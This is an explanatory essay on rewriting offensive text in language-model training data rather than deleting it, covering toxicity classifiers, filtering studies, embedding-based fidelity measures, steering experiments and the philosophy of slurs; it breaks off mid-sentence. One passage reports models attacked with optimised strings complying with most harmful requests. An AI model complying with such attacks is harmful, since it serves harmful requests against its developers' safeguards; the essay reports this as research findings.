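# Rewriting offensive training text instead of removing it

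## What does it mean to rewrite offensive training text, and what are the alternatives?

Developers who find insults, slurs or threats in a language model's training data usually delete the documents that contain them. They can instead rewrite the documents by having another model (the rewriter) paraphrase each one to remove the offensive wording and keep the information. The language model then trains on the paraphrases.

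A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which the developer runs it on an enormous collection of text, largely web pages, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each prediction to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody labels which sentences are true or polite, so the model learns insults the same way it learns facts and grammar. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often questions with good answers. After that, the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. Offensive text can enter at either stage, but pretraining uses far too much text for people to read, so developers have to find the offensive parts automatically.

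### How developers find offensive text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods of removing offensive text. The crudest, which the developers of Meta's Llama 3 used, is to remove every page from a list of blocked sites. This gets rid of a lot of pornography but little of the abuse on ordinary sites. Another method is to filter the text itself with a word list. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed any document containing an entry from a public list of obscene words. Such lists ignore context. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of the word "bitch", all referring to female dogs or other animals.

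The third method uses a classifier, a smaller model trained on texts that people have marked as toxic (the usual research term for offensive) or harmless. The classifier scores each new text, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Removing text by any of these methods is called filtering.

The choice of filter greatly affects what gets removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters over the same samples of web text. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences that named a Western woman, while Perspective, the best-known classifier, removed 0.13 per cent. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones disclose little. They found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral's Mixtral, and only a couple of generic sentences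 in the one on Google's Gemma. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the developers of most commercial models removed.

### What a toxicity score measures

Perspective is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of those papers and to grade the output of language models in 61. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. The people who labelled Perspective's training examples followed a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.

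The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that no real corpus has that balance. Most users take the score as the chance that a reader would find the text toxic, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. Researchers then use a threshold such as 0.7 to label text as toxic or not, often without reporting which threshold they used.

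Perspective flags harmless text and misses hateful text. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective too often flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hate. It misses hate that contains no rude words. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The classifier seems to depend heavily on surface features such as dialect and the names of groups, partly because it gets only a short text, with no information about who is speaking to whom.

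In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four pretraining filters with human judgement. Their annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged, including a sentence from a review that named a drag queen among the most compelling characters. That figure is not an error rate for the web at large, because the annotators were two linguistics students who read 500 sentences, and the researchers had deliberately picked many on which the automatic systems disagreed. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a newer safety model marked as toxic or demeaning.

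Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service shuts down after 31 December 2026. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects the same notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". This is a problem for anyone who judges rewrites by their score, because removing the swear words may lower the score without removing the contempt.

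### One post, four treatments

Suppose that a web crawl picks up this (invented) forum post:

> The idiots who run the 14 bus moved the last one from 11.40 to 10.15 in March and told nobody. Useless morons, the lot of them.

The departure times in the post are part of its propositional content, its true-or-false claims about the world, and anyone with two timetables can check them. The contempt for the bus company is the post's tone. A developer has four options for handling the post.

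| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Keep | The post as it stands |
| Label | A marker for offensive content, followed by the post as it stands |
| Rewrite | "The company that runs the 14 bus moved the last departure from 11.40 to 10.15 in March and did not announce the change." |

Deleting the post usually removes the rest of the thread too, since filters tend to work on whole documents. That might include a polite reply with the new timetable. Little is lost if the company's website has the same facts, but the model can't learn them if the post is the only record.

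A model that trains on the unaltered post can learn the bus times, but it also becomes slightly more likely to continue a complaint about buses with the word "morons". Labelling is meant to let the model learn the information without reproducing the insult. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) insert a special tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model generates text, they steer it away from continuations that make the tag likely.

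The rewrite in the table keeps the times, the month and the lack of an announcement. It drops the suggestion that the people in charge are bad at their jobs, which is arguably a claim. Even in a post this simple, it isn't obvious whether that suggestion is part of the tone or the content.

Developers can combine these treatments. Arnett and colleagues score each text from 0 to 3 on four kinds of discrimination and on violence, then add up the five scores. Broadly, they leave a text alone if it totals 3 or less, attach a written content warning at 4 to 6, and have it rewritten at 7 or above. Other researchers compare the options. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a small pretraining study, compares a run that included toxic sentences rewritten by a model to preserve their meaning with a run that left those sentences out.

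### From comment moderation to training data

The idea of rewriting rude text comes from comment moderation. When a platform took down an abusive comment, it lost any useful information the comment contained, which a civil paraphrase could keep. Researchers treated the problem as text style transfer, which means changing how a text sounds while keeping its content. *SomethingAwful at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Pletenev, 2024) traces this work back to a 2018 paper by Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi on offensive language in social media. ParaDetox, a system introduced in 2022, was trained on crowdsourced pairs of toxic sentences and neutral paraphrases. Large language models have since made such pairs less necessary, because a written instruction and a few examples are often enough.

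Rewriting offensive text for use as training data is a more recent practice. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025, Google DeepMind) presents it as a move from content moderation to dataset curation. Moderators need comments that people can tolerate reading, whereas developers need text that can still teach a model what the original would have, and nobody will read most of that text.

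### Detoxifying and recontextualizing

"Rewriting" can mean two quite different operations. One is a detoxifying rewrite, which removes the offensive tone and leaves everything else as it was, as in the table's version of the bus post. Jiang and colleagues use this kind. They instruct the rewriter to preserve true facts and as much detail as possible, and not to add "any extra opinions, judgements, or commentary".

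Recontextualization adds material such as explanations, warnings or a moral. A recontextualized bus post might read: "People sometimes get angry when a timetable changes. Calling the staff names is hurtful and does not bring the bus back. Since March the last 14 bus has left at 10.15 instead of 11.40, and the company did not announce the change." The facts are the same, but two of the three sentences now explain the anger and discourage name-calling.

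Maini and colleagues produced over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of rewritten text this way. Their rewriter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, turned harmful web pages into podcast scripts, textbook chapters and family conversations for middle-school children. The prompts require the rewrite to state why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and every sentence must be safe when read in isolation. One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the victims' bodies and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent talks about racism and kindness. The excerpt printed in the paper omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds trees that the original never mentions. The original caption described something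 horrible in a flat tone, so a detoxifying rewrite would have had almost nothing to change.

Rewriting is usually justified as detoxification, which removes the insult and keeps the information. Maini and colleagues name their method openly, but they too describe it as rephrasing that preserves the facts. If a model trained on such data complies with fewer harmful requests, the cause may be the missing offensive text or the billions of tokens of added moral instruction, and comparing the model with one trained on raw data can't separate these causes.

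Careful instructions do not fully prevent a rewriter from changing a text's message. Arnett and colleagues asked their model to stay close to the source's style and wording. But when a text contained only a toxic belief, with nothing neutral to keep, the model rewrote all of it in what they call "an anti-toxic manner".

### The aim, stated formally

Jiang and colleagues put the aim in a form that covers private data and other problems as well as offence. Take a dataset D of texts x. For each x, the rewriter should produce a text y that solves

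minimise Δ(x, y) subject to h(y) = 1.

Here h is a test that returns 1 if a text meets the chosen criterion and 0 if it does not. For offensive text, the criterion might be a toxicity score below 0.1. Δ is a distance between the two texts, so a small Δ means little has changed. The outputs form the refined dataset D′.

A good rewrite passes the test while staying as close to the original as possible. The unaltered offensive post has a distance of zero but fails, and an empty page passes but at a large distance. What counts as close depends entirely on Δ. If Δ counts altered words, the best version of the bus post is the original with "idiots" and "morons" blanked out. If Δ counts altered facts, a dry summary does as well as a lively paraphrase. A Δ that treats every difference alike would penalise removing the offensive tone, which is the purpose of rewriting. The developer needs a distance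 that ignores changes in offensive tone but counts every other change, including additions. Jiang and colleagues leave Δ abstract and rely on the prompt instead.

### Embedding similarity

In practice the usual stand-in is embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For the vectors a and b of two texts, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

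cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine can serve as Δ.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use the cosine to choose among candidates. Their rewriter produces several versions y of a text x at different levels of randomness, and they keep the one with the highest value of

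λ(1 − t(y)) + (1 − λ) s(x, y),

where t is the Detoxify score, s is the cosine similarity, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. This is a looser aim than the one above, because offence and fidelity now trade against each other. Say λ is 0.5. A candidate with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.80 gets 0.875. Another with toxicity 0.20 and similarity 0.97 gets 0.885 and wins, although it would fail a test that demanded a toxicity below 0.1.

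The bigger problem is that embeddings mainly reflect a text's topic, and much less what it asserts. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. The models did better on a larger set of sentence pairs, but were still unreliable. When people had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77 per cent of cases. When people had judged them only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

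The problem is worse in long sentences because one small word has less weight in them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about Fulbright grants that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

A rewrite of the bus post could therefore score very well even if it said that the company did announce the change. Jiang and colleagues print a 4chan message whose rewrite changes the meaning in a similar way. In the original, the poster accuses another user of seeming to want the country "swarmed by foreigners". In the rewrite, that user is "concerned about immigration". The rewrite keeps the topic and removes the insult, but it gives the user roughly the opposite view.

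## What does a model lose when offensive text is removed?

Rewriting takes computing time and, as the 4chan message about immigration shows, can change what a text means. Deleting the text is simpler and takes less computing time. Rewriting is therefore only worth doing if deletion would deprive the model of something useful that a rewrite would preserve.

The fullest evidence on deletion comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age, sources or filtering of the data. To test toxicity filtering, they took a copy of C4 without its word-list filter, scored every document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95, which removes only the text Perspective flags most confidently,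 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which raises the share of offensive text by removing the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

To measure toxic generation, they gave each model the openings of web texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set. They sampled 25 continuations of each opening and counted how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on collections of hateful and harmless text and tested how well it told the two apart. They also fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on about thirty question-answering datasets. The last two columns of the table show the change relative to the model trained on all of C4.

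| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
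| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text. For offensive prompts, the share fell from 84.6 to 55.0 per cent, so the model trained on the filtered data still usually produced something toxic within 25 tries.

Filtering hurt identification mostly on hard cases. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool hate-speech detectors, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at identification on every dataset. The researchers found a milder trade-off when they filtered the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, code and academic papers.

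Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so a difference of about one per cent may be chance, though the steady decline from one threshold to the next is less likely to be. The generation results probably make the filter look slightly more effective than it is, because the researchers used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score the models' output. Many of the question-answering datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, so a lower score on those may reflect worse reading comprehension rather than less knowledge.

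### Missing content or less data?

Longpre and colleagues admit that question answering may have suffered simply because the filtered models had less data. This is less likely because every model trained for the same number of steps, or roughly 185 billion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without its word-list filter. The model trained on everything therefore saw most of its text about once, and the model trained on 61 per cent of it saw its text about one and a half times. This is a rough estimate, since the two groups counted tokens differently and Longpre and colleagues removed duplicates. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite earlier work in which repeating text brought diminishing returns only after about four passes.

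Removing text can help or hurt a model, depending largely on which text the filter removes. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 27 per cent of C4 that a quality classifier rated lowest, question answering improved by 1.2 per cent. When they removed a similar amount, 24 per cent, with a toxicity filter, it got 2.0 per cent worse.

The highly toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as average, and they had higher quality scores than the harmless ones. In the Pile, books were among the best-written sources and also the most toxic, presumably because novels contain plenty of swearing and sex. A strict toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, well-edited prose, and losing that prose may hurt the model more than losing the offensive content.

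Filtering out offensive text did moderate damage to one model overall, and most of the harm was to its ability to predict offensive language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document that scored above 0.05 on Perspective. This very strict threshold left 22 per cent of the documents. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Filtering raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic test documents and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic. A model about a third of the size, trained without the extra filtering, had losses of 2.55 and 2.91 on the same two groups. The filtered model still predicted harmless text better than this smaller one, but it was far worse on offensive text.

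*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* included a control that these two studies lacked. In one run the researchers dropped all the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.4 per cent of a 100-million-word corpus, and in another they dropped the same number of harmless sentences. Both models did slightly worse, by about the same amount, on tests of grammar and simple world knowledge. Only removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias, measured as a preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites. In these small models, the general loss came from having less text. But almost any cut might hurt with a corpus this small, and the tests would not have detected missing facts about less common subjects.

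Removing text for any reason may hurt a model more when the developer has plenty of computing power but not enough text. Mohri and colleagues took a 670-million-token sample of raw web text, applied five common filters, and trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest models did best on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw sample, and some even benefited when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. The five filters select for English and for quality, so the experiment did not test toxicity filtering, but it does show that large models can learn from text that developers would normally consider worthless. Longpre and colleagues' models went through their data only once or twice, so they would not have shown this effect.

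### Adding 4chan to the training data

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let pretraining teach a model to recognise abuse, and rely on later methods to stop it from producing any. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea on Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of racist and sexual abuse, until the posts made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the data. They trained each version twice. A shortage of clean text can't explain the results, because every version had the same amount, but the models with more 4chan text also trained on somewhat more text in total.

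The researchers then tried to make the finished models less toxic, mainly by steering. This method works on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. It identifies the 30 heads (out of 384) whose activity best distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then shifts their activity in the harmless direction while the model writes, by a small or large amount. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of their continuations of prompts from two test sets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

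| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
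| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but when both were steered it was less toxic at every steering strength. The steered models were least toxic with 10 per cent 4chan text. With more, they became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model.

Steering also raises a model's loss on ordinary text, and the comparison is less one-sided once this is counted. On ToxiGen the 4chan model is still clearly better, because weak steering makes it less toxic than strong steering makes the clean model, with a much smaller increase in loss. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage nearly disappears. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have almost the same toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) and almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88).

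Other methods gave mixed results. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 37.6, nearly the same. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 4chan model 27.5. Li and colleagues also tried labelling the toxicity of the training text and then prompting for harmless output. This worked fairly well on ToxiGen, with scores of 22.0 and 19.0 for two kinds of label, but the RealToxicityPrompts scores were 28.3 and 30.1, close to the untreated clean model's.

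They also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the clean model complied with 46 per cent of the requests and the 4chan model with 38.5 per cent. The difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. Without steering, both models complied with about 80 per cent of the requests.

Adding 4chan text made little difference to general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text, 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent and 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent. Li and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training tokens, so the posts replaced ordinary web pages. This weakens the claim that offensive text carries much general knowledge but doesn't refute it. Guessing would get 25 per cent on MMLU, and a real difference could fail to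 show up in models that score so close to that. 4chan posts are also quite unlike the novels and long articles that a toxicity filter removes from a general corpus.

### Why seeing abuse might make a model easier to steer

Li and colleagues explain their result by how a network stores concepts. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The model has many more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for medicine, for example, then pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at writing about medicine.

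They call this overlap entanglement. To calculate it for a concept i, they compare its direction v_i with the direction v_j of every other concept, all scaled to length 1, and take the closest match:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The hypothesis is that concepts that appear more often in training get more separate directions. Abuse is so rare in a filtered corpus that toxicity may share its direction with a common, unrelated concept.

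The researchers tested this on a toy model that had to learn twelve artificial patterns with only four internal dimensions. The four patterns that were rare at first had higher entanglement than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of these patterns, the patterns' entanglement fell towards the average.

The Olmo models were tested with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell toxic text from harmless text using the activity of a single attention head. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the clean one. This gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, and steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

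The steering results only partly fit this explanation. If toxicity has a cleaner direction in the 4chan model, steering should reduce toxicity there with less harm to the model's other abilities. Weak steering did so, raising the loss by 0.03 in both models while lowering the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 4chan model and by 5 in the clean one. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly only in the toy model, and the probes are indirect evidence for it in the larger models.

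Maini and colleagues likewise found that training on safe data alone does not produce the safest model, and they suspect that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. Filtering does seem to work against hazardous scientific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that removed text related to biological threats, suggests that filtering works less well against abuse because abuse requires no precise knowledge, so a model can produce it after seeing very little of it.

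### Harmless text that filters remove

The losses described so far concern text that is mostly offensive. Filters also remove a lot of text that isn't. The best-documented case is the word list used to filter C4, which was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had skipped its word-list filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8 per cent), but these contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21 per cent). The removed documents were therefore about three times as long, on average, as the ones that stayed. One would expect this from a rule that removes a whole document for one word, since a longer document has more chances to contain it.

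The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document removed. The researchers also read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people. Most were offensive or sexual, but 22 per cent of those with the word "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" were neither, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

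The list also removed 42 per cent of the documents in African-American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, 0.07 per cent of C4 was in African-American English. Dodge and colleagues identified the dialects with a statistical model built from tweets and census data. The model may well misclassify some web pages, but the error would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size.

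These figures are from 2021. Stranisci and Hardmeier's 2025 comparison of filters included the same list, but they looked at the people named in a text and not at its dialect. The list is also an inefficient way to reduce toxic generation. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, it removed 21 per cent of C4 and reduced toxic generation by about a quarter. Perspective, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved a similar reduction by removing 14 per cent.

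A classifier discards less text unnecessarily, but its mistakes affect the same groups. Welbl and colleagues found that their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses about equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). Filtering by Perspective score made it worse at both, and more so for actresses. Among the ethnic groups they tested, performance fell most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Performance also fell more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, and the unfiltered model was already worse at the former.

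The same bias affects the measurement of success. Human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong filtering, the raters judged as harmless most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as highly toxic. In the most heavily filtered model, 30 per cent of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

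Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage when they detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining. They used pairs of harmless tweets with the same message in two dialects, so a difference in topic can't explain the result. The original model's perplexity (a number that grows exponentially with the loss) was about three times as high on the African-American English version as on the other. Under the strongest setting of one detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high. This method steers the model while it writes and doesn't change the training data, so we can't infer much about the size of filtering's effect, but the cause probably applies to both. The people who label a classifier's training examples often misjudge African-American English as rude, and much real abuse mentions minorities.

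Developers can preserve more of a model's harmless abilities by removing smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models lost less harmless ability for the same reduction in the targeted ability, though the experiment filtered medical text rather than offensive text.

### What a rewrite could recover

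Of these studies, only *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* included a run on rewritten text. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences, and discarded the few that it couldn't detoxify. The model trained on the rewritten corpus did slightly better than the one trained on the original, while the model trained after deletion did slightly worse. But rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little, and much less than deletion did. The researchers suspect that Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus.

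The gain in performance makes sense if deletion hurts the model mainly by removing long, well-written documents that contain some offensive language. A rewriter could clean up a few lines of a novel or a health article and leave the rest for the model to learn from. The benefit would depend on how strict the filter is. At a threshold of 0.95, Longpre and colleagues found almost no loss in question answering, so rewriting could recover very little.

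A detoxifying rewrite removes offensive wording from the training data just as deletion does, so a model trained on rewrites should be about as poor at recognising hate speech as one trained after deletion. If Li and colleagues are right, it should also be about as hard to steer. A model trained on recontextualized text might do somewhat better, since that text is at least about abuse, but the text still contains few real examples.

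Rewriting would only partly help with text that a filter flags by mistake. The developer still needs a classifier to choose what to rewrite, and it will pick out the same harmless pages in African-American English. Rewriting would keep the information in those pages, but most rewriters probably write standard English unless told otherwise. The model would then see no more of the dialect than if the developer had deleted the pages.

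## Can the tone of a text be separated from what it says?

A detoxifying rewrite is possible only if the offensive tone of a text can be separated from its information. This looks easy in the post about the 14 bus. Philosophers of language have long studied harder cases to work out what insults and slurs mean, and they disagree about whether a neutral word can ever mean the same as an offensive one.

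### Expressing a feeling and describing it

Much of this work goes back to an unpublished lecture by the philosopher David Kaplan on the words "ouch" and "oops". The sentence "I just felt a sudden sharp pain" describes a feeling and can be true or false, while "Ouch!" expresses the feeling, as LibreTexts' *Expressive meaning* explains. It would be odd to reply "That's false" to "Ouch!", although someone who says it without being in pain has misused the word. Linguists call the kind of meaning "ouch" has expressive, in contrast to propositional (or descriptive) meaning.

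"Ouch" has only expressive meaning, but most offensive words occur in sentences that also make claims. "The damn dog is on the sofa" is true exactly when "The dog is on the sofa" is true. In *The expressive dimension*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2007) argues that words such as "damn" and "bastard" have a different kind of meaning from descriptive words. His main evidence is that if you negate a sentence, turn it into a question or put it after "if", you no longer assert its claim, but the insult usually stands. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, illustrates this pattern with the phrase "that damn bastard John". In many cases, the listener learns that the speaker thinks little of John even when the phrase is deeply embedded in a sentence.

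Changing the tense doesn't remove the contempt either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language*, a survey by Ralph DiFranco, uses Potts's example "That bastard Kresge was late for work yesterday". The speaker can't sensibly add that Kresge is no bastard today because he arrived on time. The word "bastard" expresses the speaker's contempt at the moment of speaking, even though the lateness was yesterday.

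The test has exceptions. "Steve is not a bastard" insults nobody, and "Suppose our new employee is a bastard" leaves open whether the employee is one. In these sentences the speaker denies or supposes the insult itself, rather than making it in passing. Potts (2013) limits his examples mainly to phrases such as "that jerk Kresge" and makes no claims about slurs or sentences such as "Dirk is an asshole".

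Potts's test helps answer whether the suggestion of incompetence in the bus post is tone or content. The negated sentence "The idiots who run the 14 bus did not move the last one" still insults the company, so "idiots" is not part of the claim about the timetable, and a rewriter can drop it. But the post's second sentence only calls the staff useless morons, and negating it ("They are not useless morons") defends them. By this test, the second sentence makes a claim, roughly that the people in charge are bad at their jobs, and the neutral rewrite lost it.

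### Can a number represent an attitude?

Potts models the emotional side of a conversation with entries of the form

⟨a, I, b⟩

where a is the person who has the feeling, b is its target, and I is an interval on a scale from −1 to 1. The interval [−1, 1] covers the whole scale and means that a is indifferent to b. [−0.5, 0] means that a has negative feelings about b, and a narrower interval means a more intense feeling. If Bill calls George a bastard, the facts under discussion stay the same, but Bill's interval for George might shift from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0]. An ideal detoxifying rewrite would then be a sentence that makes the same claim without shifting any interval downwards.

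The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that plain facts also shift the intervals. Bill can have the same effect by mentioning that George is late and badly dressed for the office. A rewriter required to keep every interval steady would have to delete these facts. The scale also can't distinguish racist contempt from personal dislike, since both are just negative numbers. A toxicity score has the same weakness when a developer uses it as the only measure of tone.

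Potts also notes that people find it very hard to say what expressives mean. But people also struggle to paraphrase "the" and "but", and *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) argues that such difficulty is a poor test for expressive meaning. If so, the difficulty doesn't show that a rewriter can't put the tone of a text into neutral words. Schlenker (2007), in *Expressive presuppositions*, offers a theory on which the attitude is easier to state. He argues that a speaker who uses an expressive presupposes, or takes for granted, a fact about their own state of mind, just as someone who says "John stopped smoking" takes for granted that John used to smoke. On this theory, a rewriter could keep the information in "the damn dog" by writing that the owner is annoyed with the dog.

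A text's claims should be easier to rewrite than its tone. McCready (2014) argues in *Expressives and Expressivity* that truth-conditional content, the part of a sentence's meaning that makes it true or false, is always translatable. If this also holds for paraphrase within a language, no claim depends on a particular offensive wording.

### What does a slur mean?

Slurs are a harder case than "bastard" because they insult even in a sentence that denies they apply. Saying that Ben is not a [slur for Jews], because he isn't Jewish, corrects a mistake about Ben but still insults Jews. Slurs are also offensive regardless of the speaker's intentions, as when someone uses a slur for Italians while declaring a love of them.

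Yet slurs also seem to describe people. Someone who applies a slur for Hispanic people to an Italian is being offensive and also gets a fact wrong. Any theory of slurs has to explain both the insult and the mistake. The table gives four of the main theories. None of the philosophers behind them was writing about training data, so the last column is an inference from what they say.

| Account | What the slur adds to the neutral name of the group | Can the neutral name replace it? |
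|---|---|---|
| Neutral core plus attitude (Saka; a related version by Whiting) | Contempt or a negative suggestion, which has no effect on whether the sentence is true | Yes, as far as the claim goes |
| Derogatory claim (Hom) | A claim that members of the group deserve bad treatment | No, because the sentence would make a different claim |
| Perspective (Camp) | Allegiance to a hostile way of thinking about the group | Yes, but the way of thinking may persist in the rest of the text |
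| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Nothing in its meaning; society forbids the word | Yes, with no loss of meaning |

The oldest answer is that a word has a neutral core of meaning separate from its tone. The logician Gottlob Frege held that "dog" and "cur" refer to the same animals and differ only in "colouring", which doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. A rewriter that replaces offensive words with polite synonyms makes the same assumption. Frege thought colouring was a subjective association in each person's mind. This makes it hard to explain why a slur is offensive no matter who says it, so later versions of the view treat the contempt as part of the word's conventional meaning.

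Christopher Hom's 2008 account rejects the neutral core. On his view, to call a person x by a slur is to say that

x ought to suffer p₁, …, pₙ for being d₁, …, dₙ, all because x is N,

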